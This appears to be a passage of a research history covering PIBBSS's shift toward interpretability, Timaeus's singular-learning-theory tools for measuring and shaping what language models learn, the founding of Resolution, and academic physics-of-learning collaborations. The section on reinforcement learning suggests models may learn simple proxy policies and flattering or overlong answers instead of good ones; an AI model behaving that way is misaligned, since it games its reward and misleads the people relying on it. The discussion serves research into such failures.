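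Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that the model of the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache inspired much of the work, and Anthropic invited both to comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of discussion with Lindsey while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. The fellowships were meant to encourage this kind of exchange, but this one took place without a fellowship. Because the two influenced the report and the theory under discussion is their own, they are not fully independent judges of the work.

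The analogy is limited because, in Dehaene and Naccache's theory, feedback loops between distant brain areas keep information in the workspace, whereas a transformer passes each token's activations forward through its layers only once. Similar function also does not imply similar experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

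### The microprocessor objection

Ammann and Nesic quote one of the 2023 fellows, who wrote that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one". The usual reply is Olah's point that researchers can record everything in an artificial neural network and intervene exactly where they like.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed that a lesion study can mislead even when a system is as accessible as a language model. They studied a simulated microprocessor from an early generation of home computers and treated the three video games it ran as its behaviours. When they removed the transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one game. By the logic of a lesion study, some of these would be the transistors for Donkey Kong, but each one contributes to a general operation, such as adding two numbers, that the game happens to need. Jonas and Kording could see the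 mistake because engineers had designed the chip and knew how it worked, but nobody has such a design for a language model.

Ablating a feature in a language model can lead to the same error. It can also lead to the opposite one. Networks often have several mechanisms for the same task, so removing the units involved in an unwanted behaviour may not remove the behaviour, as Mineault and colleagues note. More precise interventions help. If replacing "rabbit" with "green" produces a line that ends in "green", that supports a specific prediction, whereas a deletion may show only that something broke.

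A stricter test is to build the proposed mechanism and see whether it works. Researchers who had found curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier set the weights of an artificial circuit by hand, following their explanation, and it reproduced the main behaviour of the trained circuit. Neuroscientists cannot do this with a piece of cortex. Researchers have also built small transformer circuits from explicit programs, but this method is far from working on a whole language model.

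## 2024 to 2025: PIBBSS changes course

In its first two summers PIBBSS supported 38 fellows, few of whom worked on the internals of neural networks. From January 2024 it also supported a few researchers for longer periods and chose some research directions itself. Some supporters worried that it was becoming another interpretability programme, and argued about this in public in September 2024. By early 2026 PIBBSS had changed its name to Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt).

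### Longer support for fewer people

By the end of their three months, many of the first fellows had not finished anything others could read. In the autumn of 2023, PIBBSS advertised an affiliate programme that would pay researchers $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to a year or more. It expected to hire two to six people. Affiliates would pursue their own research agendas, write a report every quarter and attend quarterly retreats. PIBBSS wanted people who already understood AI risk well, unlike many of its first fellows.

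By April 2024, PIBBSS had five affiliates and three full-time staff. In a hiring notice that month, it announced that it was moving away from general efforts to bring people into the field and towards particular research bets that its staff found promising (PIBBSS, 2024). Its results would depend much more on the taste of a few people.

PIBBSS explained that taste in a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects. It wanted to produce new research leads with their own ideas instead of adding staff to existing agendas. Because senior theorists often have little practice running machine learning experiments, it paired them with research engineers. It says this help significantly improved the quality and speed of Adam Shai's experiments, which led to Simplex. It agreed with pure theorists that safety requires new concepts, but thought experiments on current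 models could help find them.

In the request, PIBBSS also said that mechanistic interpretability researchers did too little to rule out the null hypothesis, relied on labels that might reflect spurious correlations, and rarely showed that an explanation was faithful, meaning that it tracks the mechanism the model uses. PIBBSS was moving towards interpretability but did not plan to copy the field's usual practice.

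PIBBSS started a project called Horizon Scanning to write reports on research agendas and identify possible affiliates. It also hired three researchers for the summer of 2024 to set technical priorities for the affiliate programme and begin scouting. Dmitry Vaintrob was a mathematician whose interests included quantum field theory, Lauren Greenspan had a doctorate in high-energy physics, and Eric Winsor had studied mathematics and worked on interpretability. None was a biologist or social scientist, although the name PIBBSS refers to biological and social systems. The organisation's own research later moved towards statistical physics.

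PIBBSS estimated that a fellow cost $30,000 for three months and an affiliate $50,000 for six, so one affiliate for a year cost about as much as three fellows. The organisation asked for $3 million to cover 18 months, or $1.2 million for a minimal year with ten fellows and four technical staff. Gavin Leech, a donor who had volunteered on its admissions team, believed that it usually had less than a year's money in hand, which is awkward for an organisation that wants to offer researchers a long-term home. In January 2025 PIBBSS still planned to spend unrestricted donations on more fellows before more affiliates.

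On 1 July 2024 Nora Ammann announced that she was stepping down as director and joining the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Lucas Teixeira, who had been managing the affiliates' research, took charge of research, and Dušan Nešić continued to run operations. Ammann joined a new board, along with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had brought Daniel Murfet and Paul Riechers into the field. The change of course had begun while Ammann was director, with the affiliate programme and the April notice.

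### The 2024 fellows

PIBBSS moved the summer fellowship from Prague to London in 2024. Fellows spent all three months at LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers, instead of working remotely for the first half. Clem von Stengel became the programme's first dedicated director. PIBBSS had to drop the closing retreat because its budget was tight, and later concluded that the retreat had been more valuable than it had realised. PIBBSS listed 12 fellows, six fewer than the year before, and described them as more senior on average.

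| Main subject | Fellows | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and the theory of learning | 4 | Matthew Clarke, Jan Bauer, Yevgeny Liokumovich, Wesley Erickson |
| Agency, consciousness, causality and emergence | 4 | Mateusz Bagiński, Euan McLean, Magdalena Wache, Nadine Spychala |
| Behaviour and safety of language models | 3 | Aron Vallinder, Baram Sosis, Agustin Martinez Suñé |
| Preparation for journalism on AI safety | 1 | Shaun Raviv |

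The first group includes Clarke's work on sparse autoencoders, Bauer's on in-context learning, Liokumovich's on singular learning theory and Erickson's on random noise in gradient descent. Sosis's project might be a fifth. He tried several ways to measure what a language model believes while it reasons, but PIBBSS does not specify whether they involved looking inside the model.

The share of such projects rose from two in 18 in 2023 to four in 12 in 2024. If the 30 fellows were randomly reassigned between the two years, at least four of the six with such projects would land in 2024 about 15 per cent of the time, so the lists alone are weak evidence of a trend. PIBBSS itself reported more work on current machine learning systems than in 2023. It also planned to restore the variety of research directions, which it called its usual strength, in future cohorts. This suggests that the organisers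 had also noticed some narrowing.

In its retrospective, PIBBSS reports that six of eight mentors rated the outcomes 7 out of 10 or higher. Eight of nine were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again, and most considered the mentoring more useful than their typical work. These figures are encouraging, but PIBBSS does not report how many mentors did not respond or what a 7 meant. The mentors had also made the final choice of fellows, which gave them a reason to rate the outcomes generously. The 2022 survey asked a different question about quality, so the results cannot be compared to tell whether the research improved.

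One mentor called a project "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". PIBBSS does not name the project, though Clarke's fits best. Taken literally, that means about three in ten papers in the field were better. This is a strong result for a cancer researcher's first summer on the subject, especially since fellows had struggled with current machine learning in 2022. But the organisers were betting on rare successes, and a paper at that level is good but not rare. The estimate also comes from only one person, presumably the project's supervisor.

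Other fellows had results outside interpretability. Wache completed a paper on how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another. A conference on multi-agent systems accepted an extended abstract of Vallinder's study of cooperation among language models. Martinez Suñé received a postdoc offer. Fellows and mentors wanted more technical help with experiments, a more cohesive cohort and more support after the summer. PIBBSS offered the full retrospective only to funders.

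### The argument over blue-sky research

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000 in September 2024, the minimum the project needed, and posted his reasons under PIBBSS's funding request. He valued what he called blue-sky research, which has a low chance of success but might be critical if alignment turns out to be harder than he expects. He also wanted more "connectors", people who link theory with experiment and sometimes start new lines of research. He thought training one takes a year or two, whereas MATS lasts ten weeks and chooses people who suit its mentors' existing interests.

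Kidd's main reservation was that PIBBSS might be giving up such research for mainstream interpretability. He wrote that this might bring in more money, but that AI safety needed a home for "weird ideas". His objection must be to conventional work within interpretability, because the first success he credited to PIBBSS, Shai's, is in interpretability, and he counted interpretability as basic research when he described MATS. He also observed that large funders had been moving away from both interpretability and the theory of agency, so it is not obvious that the change would have brought in more money.

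Ammann replied as a former director who no longer spoke for the organisation. She had not been entirely happy with the concrete research outputs of the first two years. In her experience, many intriguing theories had led nowhere because nothing forced their proponents to make them testable. She still wanted ambitious theory from many disciplines, but in regular contact with experiments. She thought PIBBSS could develop very early ideas until they had enough evidence to attract support elsewhere. She gave Shai's work as an example, though she noted that it was already relatively mature when PIBBSS took it up.

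Her complaint about output matches what PIBBSS had reported at the time, but she began to rethink the strategy in the summer of 2023, before some of the results had arrived. A 2022 fellowship project on how children and machines learn did not appear at a conference until 2024, and neither did Ninell Oldenburg's 2023 project on social norms, so some of the apparent failure was delay. But Guillaume Corlouer and a co-author started and finished a study of lying in language models during the first affiliate term, and a workshop accepted it. That favours the affiliate format, although Corlouer had already been a fellow and knew the field.

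Teixeira denied that PIBBSS was abandoning blue-sky research, by which Teixeira meant the search for new concepts without pressure for short-term applications. PIBBSS had started by treating brains and ecosystems as substitutes for future AI, but Teixeira thought current neural networks were arguably closer substitutes. Teixeira therefore preferred quick tests on current networks to the older sequence of philosophy, then mathematics, then engineering. Teixeira acknowledged that a closer substitute can still mislead, and warned against forgetting that today's systems are only stand-ins for the ones people worry about.

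Adam Scholl questioned the historical basis for this preference. He agreed that the work that founded new sciences had usually involved some feedback from the world, but thought it often looked nothing like the accepted practice of its day. He could not imagine Charles Darwin, Sadi Carnot or Claude Shannon describing their work as dependent on immediate feedback from present-day systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would admit such people. Teixeira said that it would, and that Carnot and Shannon had probably benefited from contact with the industry of their time.

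Both have a point, because theorists can study real systems without getting quick feedback. Carnot thought about steam engines and Shannon worked for a telephone company, so neither theorised in isolation. But Carnot's central idea was an ideal engine that nobody could build, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* 23 years after he returned from his voyage. These cases support studying real neural networks, but they don't show that the tests must be quick. Nor do they show that slow theorising is a good bet, since most people who theorised for decades and were wrong have been forgotten. Someone working as slowly as Darwin might find the length of the programme a bigger problem than admission, because a six-month term, even with an extension, would end long before the work was finished.

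A recent PIBBSS mentor who works in mechanistic interpretability rejected Kidd's contrast altogether. The mentor suggested that 10 to 20 per cent of the fellows should do empirical work, about half of them in interpretability, which would leave most of the programme unchanged. A very selective programme may admit people with similar backgrounds. PIBBSS could admit scientists whom MATS would turn away, and they might bring unfamiliar ideas to a field that still has no settled methods. Theorists and experimenters had also learned from each other at the retreats.

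Clarke's project supports half of this argument. It was useful work by a biologist, but it brought in few unfamiliar ideas. The proposed proportions are also hard to apply, because the share depends on which projects count as machine learning. Ammann endorsed a share of 10 to 15 per cent for machine learning projects and would have started to worry above 20. The 2024 share was 8 per cent if only Clarke's project counts, but a third if every project on the behaviour and safety of language models is included.

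Another commenter attacked the premise that theoretical research is valuable because alignment may be hard. He expected developers to go ahead with easier methods even if researchers produced good theory. Kidd said theory would still help if there were a long lull in AI progress, or if people had to check alignment research done by AI. The commenter found the second case the most persuasive argument for such work. Neither case is a reason to prefer natural scientists to mathematicians or philosophers.

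The participants agreed most about how PIBBSS selected people. Kidd had asked it to publish its methods and invite criticism. Nešić explained that alumni, mentors and other people who knew PIBBSS read the fellowship applications. Affiliates came through personal recommendations and very limited public rounds. Von Stengel, who had just run the fellowship, agreed with Kidd that openness about selection mattered and that PIBBSS was not very good at it. Outsiders have more reason to ask how an organisation makes its choices once it picks directions according to its own taste.

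### A new name and new programmes

In the April 2024 notice, PIBBSS said it would probably rebrand to reflect its changing scope, the only reason it is known to have given for a new name. The date of the change is uncertain. Advertisements for a programme with a deadline of 2 November 2025 still used "PIBBSS", while a notice of openings with deadlines in January 2026 came from "Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS)". The old name may have stayed in use in some advertisements after the change, as it has in the title of the PIBBSS Fellowship.

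The programme with the November deadline was a research residency for mathematicians, physicists and people in related fields. PIBBSS organised it with Iliad, which runs conferences and courses on the mathematics of alignment. According to *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, it lasted six weeks, in London or remotely, and paid between $6,000 and $15,000 depending on seniority. Participants were to develop a research proposal with an established mentor. PIBBSS and Iliad hoped that they would then win philanthropic funding to start research groups or join other projects. No count of such groups has turned up, though it would measure success much more clearly than a mentor's rating.

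Iliad's *Announcement* describes the residency as a pilot that developed into a taught course and a three-month fellowship, which Iliad ran with PrincInt in the summer of 2026. Iliad's *Announcing* explicitly describes the autumn fellowship as being for applied mathematics. This second source of support for mathematical theory partly answers Kidd's concern about neglected research, but it does not help a biologist or legal scholar with an unusual idea.

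PrincInt also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute, a mathematical research centre in Toronto. The postdocs would work on mathematical foundations for interpretability, such as mean-field theories, renormalization and the geometry of learning landscapes. These positions come closer than any of the fellowships to the length of time Kidd thought a connector needs. The affiliate programme may have stalled. According to an unofficial copy of PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* page from March 2026, the programme offered a higher salary of $6,000 to $10,000 a month, but PrincInt was not actively enrolling new affiliates.

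Kidd was right that PIBBSS would put more weight on interpretability, but "mainstream" was the wrong word for the positions it advertised, which were in physical and mathematical theories that most interpretability researchers do not use. The fellowship still recruited broadly. PIBBSS added a track on cooperation between AI systems for 2025, and it was still inviting ecologists, political theorists and media scholars in its call for the winter of 2026–27 (PIBBSS, 2026). This fits what Teixeira said in 2024, that PIBBSS chose affiliates for lower-risk work close to its leaders' own interests and took more varied risks with fellows.

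An open invitation does not show what the fellows went on to study. No retrospective on the 2025 or 2026 summer cohorts could be found, nor a list of the 2025 fellows, so outsiders cannot repeat the count of interpretability projects or compare the results with those of earlier years. PIBBSS says it has more than 73 alumni. The first three cohorts account for 50 of them. PIBBSS also says some alumni have gone on to Anthropic, the British government's AI institute and several universities, but it gives no dates or proportions, and these people may have left their old fields before or after the change of course.

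PIBBSS planned to hold its next cohort, the first outside Europe, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. About 20 fellows would each receive $3,000 a month, the same stipend as in 2022, and the programme would again end with a retreat.

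## 2025 to 2026: singular learning theory applied to language models

In its review of 2024, Timaeus announced that it had extended its methods to models with billions of parameters. Until then, its best-documented work on language had tracked a single measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), in a two-layer transformer with about three million weights. Over the next year, its researchers also measured how each part of a network responds to each kind of text, then used the measurements to choose training data.

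### How large the models were

Timaeus reports that a few hundred random samples of the weights often gave consistent estimates even in large models, though it had worried that larger networks would need far too many. It also reports that techniques from standard training algorithms made the sampler less sensitive to its settings. Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample the weights around the trained solution.

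Two papers from January 2026 help to check the claim about size. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, sampled six models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, cite a 2025 paper by Urdshals and colleagues for LLC estimates at the billion-parameter scale. The size researchers reached depended on what they were trying to do:

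| What researchers did | Kind of network | Largest size in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Compared LLC estimates with exact values | Deep linear networks | 100 million |
| Estimated the LLC without a known answer | Large models | About a billion |
| Measured how components respond to text | Pythia language models | 1.4 billion |
| Used those responses to change what a language model learned | Two-layer language model | 3 million |

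The largest model that either paper names has 1.4 billion parameters, at the bottom of the range Timaeus claimed. Timaeus had planned to reach tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. In January 2026, Gordon and colleagues still called it an open question whether their method would work on frontier models. Consistent estimates could also all be wrong, because language models have no known exact value to check them against.

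### A small push and its response

A physicist can study a magnet by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring how much the magnetisation changes. The ratio of this change to the strength of the field is the magnet's susceptibility. Spectroscopy similarly measures how a molecule responds to light. Chemists can identify a molecule's bonds from the frequencies it absorbs strongly.

Timaeus's researchers push a network by imagining a slight change in its training data, in which one word in one context becomes a little more common. They calculate how a component, such as an attention head, would respond. They don't have to retrain the network for this. They sample the head's weights as they did to measure its LLC, and record two numbers for each sample. The first, φ, is how much the sample raises the average loss. The second, ℓ − L, is how far the loss on the chosen word exceeds the average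 loss. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two numbers tend to rise together. Suppose there are only two samples, with φ equal to 0.1 and 0.3 and ℓ − L equal to 1 and 2. The covariance is 0.05, so χ is −0.05. If the word became more common, weights that predict it badly would become less probable. Here that means the second sample, so the average of φ would fall.

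Repeating this for every component gives each word in context a list of numbers, its susceptibility vector. Gordon and colleagues explain why similar examples should have similar vectors. They treat each example as a mixture of patterns in the text:

χ = Σ sₖ χₖ − χ̄

Here sₖ measures how much pattern k explains why this word follows this context, χₖ is the model's response to that pattern, and χ̄ is a constant. One pattern might distinguish full stops followed by a capital letter from full stops followed by a new line. If this pattern is the main reason for the next word in two examples, and the model has learned it, the examples' vectors will point in similar directions. Nobody can calculate the patterns for real text, so their link to any particular group of vectors remains a hypothesis.

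Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities in 2025, using Timaeus's three-million-weight model. They arranged the values in a table of heads and words and looked for the few combinations that accounted for most of the variation. According to Wang and Murfet, the second combination links repeated phrases to the heads of the induction circuit, which continues such phrases. In an abstract about mouse genetics, the strongest values fell on rare biochemical terms, starting with their second appearance. This combination accounts for only 2 per cent of the variation, so a researcher who did not already know about the circuit might easily have overlooked it.

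A second 2025 study, *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed these responses through training. They were small at first and grew as the model learned each pattern. On a map of the vectors, long runs of spaces formed a separate "fin".

### Clusters in a small model

Gordon and colleagues moved on to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. They sampled 780,000 words in context from 13 kinds of text, including computer code, legal documents and scientific papers. They linked each example to those with the most similar vectors, then searched the resulting network and found 510 clusters with many internal links and few external ones.

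Many clusters depend on what a word or symbol does. An asterisk belongs to one cluster when it means multiplication and to another when it marks italics. Opening and closing quotation marks fall into different clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share one. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them. In most of 30 randomly chosen clusters, they found a single theme that described more than 90 per cent of the examples.

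In the most informative check, Gordon and colleagues replaced the usual samples with random noise around the trained weights. The usual samples depend on the shape of the loss landscape, which according to SLT contains information about the network's structure. With noise, the same procedure found 288 clusters instead of 510. These clusters were smaller on average and contained less varied words, and opening and closing quotation marks were no longer separated. This supports the claim that the landscape matters. However, the procedure still found more than half as many clusters with noise, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear measure of a cluster's quality.

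They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A feature counted as a match if it was unusually active on the relevant word in at least 80 per cent of the examples they checked from a cluster. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a match. Nearly all the matching features were active in less than 5 per cent of examples from other clusters, so they were not active everywhere. But the autoencoders came from the larger Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M, and there were nearly 100,000 features to choose from. Several features can also be active on one word, while each word belongs to at most one cluster. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better, and a cluster without a match is not necessarily wrong.

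In the five larger Pythia models, examples from the same cluster still tended to have similar vectors. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the clusters reflect patterns in the data that larger models also learn. However, a method that mostly describes the text could give the same result. Running the clustering on statistics of the text alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

The method found fewer clusters in the larger models, between 241 and 358, although these models presumably know more. Gordon and colleagues suggest that this may be because sampling becomes harder, distances between vectors become noisier as the number of components grows, or responses to more patterns blur the clusters. Until they know the cause, the decline is a reason for concern about how the method will perform at a larger scale.

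### Which examples mattered, and when

Data attribution is the task of identifying which training examples shaped a model's behaviour. The usual tool, the influence function, estimates how giving one example more weight would change the trained model. Its formula assumes that the loss has a single isolated minimum, and it requires inverting a matrix of the loss's curvatures. Neural networks have directions along which the loss stays flat, where the curvature is zero, so the inversion fails unless researchers add an artificial correction called damping.

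The Bayesian influence function replaces the inverted matrix with a covariance, which measures whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together across many samples of the weights. The function is a susceptibility whose response is the loss on another example instead of a change in a head. Philipp Alexander Kreer and colleagues adapted it to individual trained networks in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025). They claim that it matches the best classical methods in accuracy and that its computation scales better with model size.

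Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used it to ask when an example matters. Jin Hwa Lee and Matthew Smith had support from another fellowship, the Pivotal Mentorship Program, and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus led the research. They start from a Bayesian phase transition between two solutions. If the first has probability p, the transition adds this term to the covariance between the losses on examples i and j:

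p(1 − p) × Δᵢ × Δⱼ

Here Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences between the two solutions' average losses on examples i and j. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the solutions are equally probable but 0.09 when one has a probability of 0.9. Influence should therefore often peak in the middle of a transition, especially for examples on which the two solutions' losses differ most, and it can also change sign.

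Lee and colleagues first tested this on a small linear network that learned facts about animals and plants. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds. Early in training, the example of a dog helped it learn about a sparrow, because both are animals. Later the dog example hindered that learning, because the network now had to tell mammals from birds. When the researchers retrained the network without the dog, the losses on other examples changed in a similar pattern. Briefly removing an example had the largest effect when its estimated influence was at its peak.

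These retraining checks are strong evidence that influence changes during training, but weaker evidence for the new tool. Damped classical influence functions showed the same trend, so someone could have made the discovery in this network by applying that older method at several points in training.

In Pythia models, the influence of repeated phrases on one another began to change after 128 training steps, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then declined. Earlier researchers had found a similar timetable for the induction circuit. Lee and colleagues also gave repeated phrases more weight at different times while training a small language model. Induction heads developed considerably faster when they added the weight as the circuit began to form than when they added it earlier. A developer who wanted to prevent an unwanted behaviour might likewise need to know both which data to change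 and when.

### Choosing data to shape a network

Wang and Murfet call the reverse task patterning. Instead of asking what structure a dataset produced, they choose a structure and calculate which change in the data should produce it. If χ is now the whole table of susceptibilities, a small change in the data, dh, produces a change in the components of

dμ = χ dh

They solve this equation for the smallest dh that produces the desired dμ. Physicists do something similar when they use weak light to find which vibrations a molecule responds to, then drive those vibrations with a strong laser to break a bond.

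They first targeted the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter model. They multiplied the loss on the words most closely linked to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4 they formed sooner, and models with a multiplier of 4 often had three instead of the usual one or two. The models with a multiplier of 0 also responded somewhat differently to word endings and numbers, and predicted ordinary text less well.

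The calculation worked, but a simpler rule might have been enough. Timaeus's researchers already identify induction patterns by looking for repeated pairs of tokens in which the second rarely follows the first, and a short script could have reweighted those tokens. In the same paper, Wang and Murfet removed the "fin" of long spaces from their map by deleting repeated spaces from the training text, and created another fin by adding long rows of closing brackets. They made both edits by hand after looking at the map. Susceptibilities would be more useful for a structure that nobody can describe in advance.

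The second experiment is harder to reproduce with a simple rule. Transformers had to decide whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data contained no strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting the parentheses. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which method it learned, because a model that only counts accepts them.

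When two solutions fit the data equally well, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. They found "almost nested" strings, which would be valid if not for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and "almost equal" strings, which have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other. They trained 100 models on each of three datasets.

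| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, every model learned to count, as the theory had predicted. This result is impressive because one could easily expect near misses to teach a model to check the nesting more carefully.

The "almost equal" strings also shifted the models towards nesting, as predicted, but not for the predicted reason. They were expected to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a theory of very small changes, since they had removed about two thirds of the original invalid strings to make room for the new ones. The method identified useful data in both cases,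 but its explanation of the effect was correct in only one. A useful follow-up would be to test whether a method that requires less computation, such as picking the examples on which the two kinds of model differ most in confidence, works equally well.

### From loss to reward

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott and colleagues (2026), extends SLT to this setting. It replaces loss with regret, the amount by which the reward of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) falls short of the best possible.

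Wang and Murfet describe a possible consequence for safety. The posterior can favour a simple policy over a complex one that has less regret. In their example, an agent receives a reward for finding cheese, which is usually in a corner. "Go to the corner" may be simpler to represent than "go to the cheese", and so more probable, even though it sometimes fails. They suggest this might also explain why models learn to write long or flattering answers instead of good ones.

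If regret behaves as loss does in the free-energy formula, the Bayesian posterior should favour the complex policy once the agent has enough experience of cheese elsewhere. But if the cheese is always in the corner during training, both policies have the same regret, and more experience of the same kind will not shift the preference to the complex one. The explanation assumes that the unwanted policy has a lower LLC, which researchers would have to measure in each case, and that reinforcement learning favours the same policies as the posterior.

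Timaeus appears to have continued in this direction. In July 2026, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed recent models whose names suggest reinforcement learning on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

### Safety and the cost of sampling

In its review of 2024, Timaeus said it hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. It had two projects with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. One would try to tell whether a model passed a test by memorising answers or by generalising. The other concerned how far a model's weights could be compressed, which affects how easily a thief could steal them from a company's computers.

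The experiments in *Towards Spectroscopy*, *Influence Dynamics* and *Patterning* involve grammar, repeated phrases, animals and parentheses. None compares an SLT tool with a simpler method on a behaviour such as deception or flattery, so they give no evidence that the tools are better at predicting or changing such behaviour. Wang and Murfet describe the safety applications as prospective and say the link between their measurements and safety needs further study. The parentheses experiment comes closest to addressing safety, because it controlled how models behaved in situations that their training data had left open, and most worries about alignment concern such situations.

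The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Training the three-million-weight model once takes the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes, each of which runs one sample of text through the network. Mapping its susceptibilities takes about 40 million. Reweighting the training data for the induction experiment took Wang and Murfet 7.7 billion, about 500 times as many as training the model.

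For the largest Pythia model, Gordon and colleagues used 40 high-end GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, for at most five days, or 4,800 GPU-hours. If the compute needed grows in proportion to the model's size, as Wang and Murfet expect for a fixed number of components, measuring a model 100 times as large could take up to 480,000 GPU-hours. Training compute grows roughly with the square of the model's size, so sampling should need less compute relative to training as models grow. Wang and Murfet also hope to train a second model to predict susceptibilities, or to intervene only during short critical periods, but they had not yet shown that either would work.

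### Resolution

In June 2026 several of Timaeus's leaders helped to found a much larger non-profit, first called Sequent. Clark (2026) describes it in *Import AI 461* as a joint effort by researchers from Timaeus and the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute. Two weeks after the launch, the founders renamed it Resolution because they had discovered another new company called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). The new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, the technique from algebraic geometry on which Watanabe built SLT.

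Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. The founding team also includes Daniel Murfet and two of Timaeus's three founders, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden. In its launch announcement, Resolution said it wanted 40 to 80 staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley. It did not explain what would happen to Timaeus as a separate organisation. The July activity on Hugging Face shows only that researchers were still using the Timaeus name.

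Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants better reasons to expect that it will be safe. It thinks AI companies rely too much on methods that work in tests but do not show when they will fail. It is pursuing several theoretical approaches because it does not consider any one of them highly likely to succeed. These include SLT and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, for example by having two systems debate each other. Resolution's founders expect SLT to provide the "knobs" for influencing a model during training, but not to determine how to set them.

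This is a smaller role than SLT had at Timaeus. The founders also write that none of the existing non-profits working on alignment theory, which include Timaeus, has yet changed how companies train frontier models. They attribute this partly to small organisations' lack of engineers and computing power. A larger organisation will help if that diagnosis is right, but not if the theory has no useful implications for frontier models.

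Resolution also plans to have AI systems do much of the research. Its founders argue that a mathematical theory gives people a way besides experiments to catch an AI system's mistakes. They admit that some mistakes will be very hard to catch and that automation may not work in time.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the philanthropic funder has committed $108 million to Resolution, and another $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Timaeus had about $2.5 million for 2025. Resolution's grant pays for small and medium-sized experiments but not for training large models, so Resolution will need access to other organisations' frontier models.

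The money may do little to help scientists new to the field. Resolution is hiring researchers, engineers and operations staff, but does not currently plan to recruit people who need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that it could reduce opportunities for early-career researchers by hiring experienced people whom smaller organisations also need.

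## 2025 to 2026: university collaborations on the physics of learning

Resolution's founders want a theory of how neural networks learn because they hope it will make AI systems safer. Many university physicists want one too, mostly out of scientific curiosity or to make training cheaper. Three of the main academic efforts are the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, the physics and AI institute IAIFI, and Harvard's Kempner Institute. None is a safety organisation, and only part of their research is about the internals of trained networks.

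### Whom they recruit, and for what

The Simons Collaboration, led by Surya Ganguli, brings together 17 established researchers and their groups. According to *EPFL joins global Simons quest to unlock the science behind AI* (Papageorgiou, 2025), it was due to start in September 2025 and run for four years. The Simons Foundation may extend such collaborations by three years and gives them up to $2 million a year. That is at most about $118,000 a year for each of the 17 researchers, roughly the cost of one junior researcher. The members include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Maissam Barkeshli, whose background is in the theory of superconductors and similar materials.

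The University of Maryland's *UMD Physicist Selected for Prestigious Simons Collaboration* describes the collaboration's plan. Members will identify phenomena that emerge in AI systems, isolate them, study them in small working groups, and combine the findings at the end. One such phenomenon is scaling laws, the regular improvement in performance as developers add data, parameters and computing power. The collaboration also plans workshops and summer schools, and Ganguli told Stanford that he hopes to bring a new generation of physicists into AI.

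The Simons Foundation's launch announcement does not mention safety. Ganguli does in his 2026 essay, where he calls scientific understanding urgent for building trustworthy systems aligned with human needs. *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation*, the programme of a meeting in New York that September, gives the aim as better, more efficient and more robust AI. Two of the eight talks, by Yasaman Bahri and Eva Silverstein, were mainly about representations inside networks. Others covered the resources needed for training, mathematical reasoning, and how much data a model needs to learn a language.

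IAIFI, led by MIT, mostly uses AI to do physics. By its own count, it has produced over 300 papers and 200 software packages since 2020. In June 2026, MIT News reported that the US National Science Foundation had renewed IAIFI's funding for five years and raised it from $4 million to $4.98 million a year. Most of IAIFI's fellows are young physicists and astronomers. Of the 15 it lists from 2021 to 2025, only Anna Golubeva clearly worked on explaining how networks learn, though Akshunna Dogra's work on when models converge might also count. The rest mainly build tools for science, for example to search for new particles. Golubeva later joined Anthropic, as did Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, a fellow who had studied dark matter.

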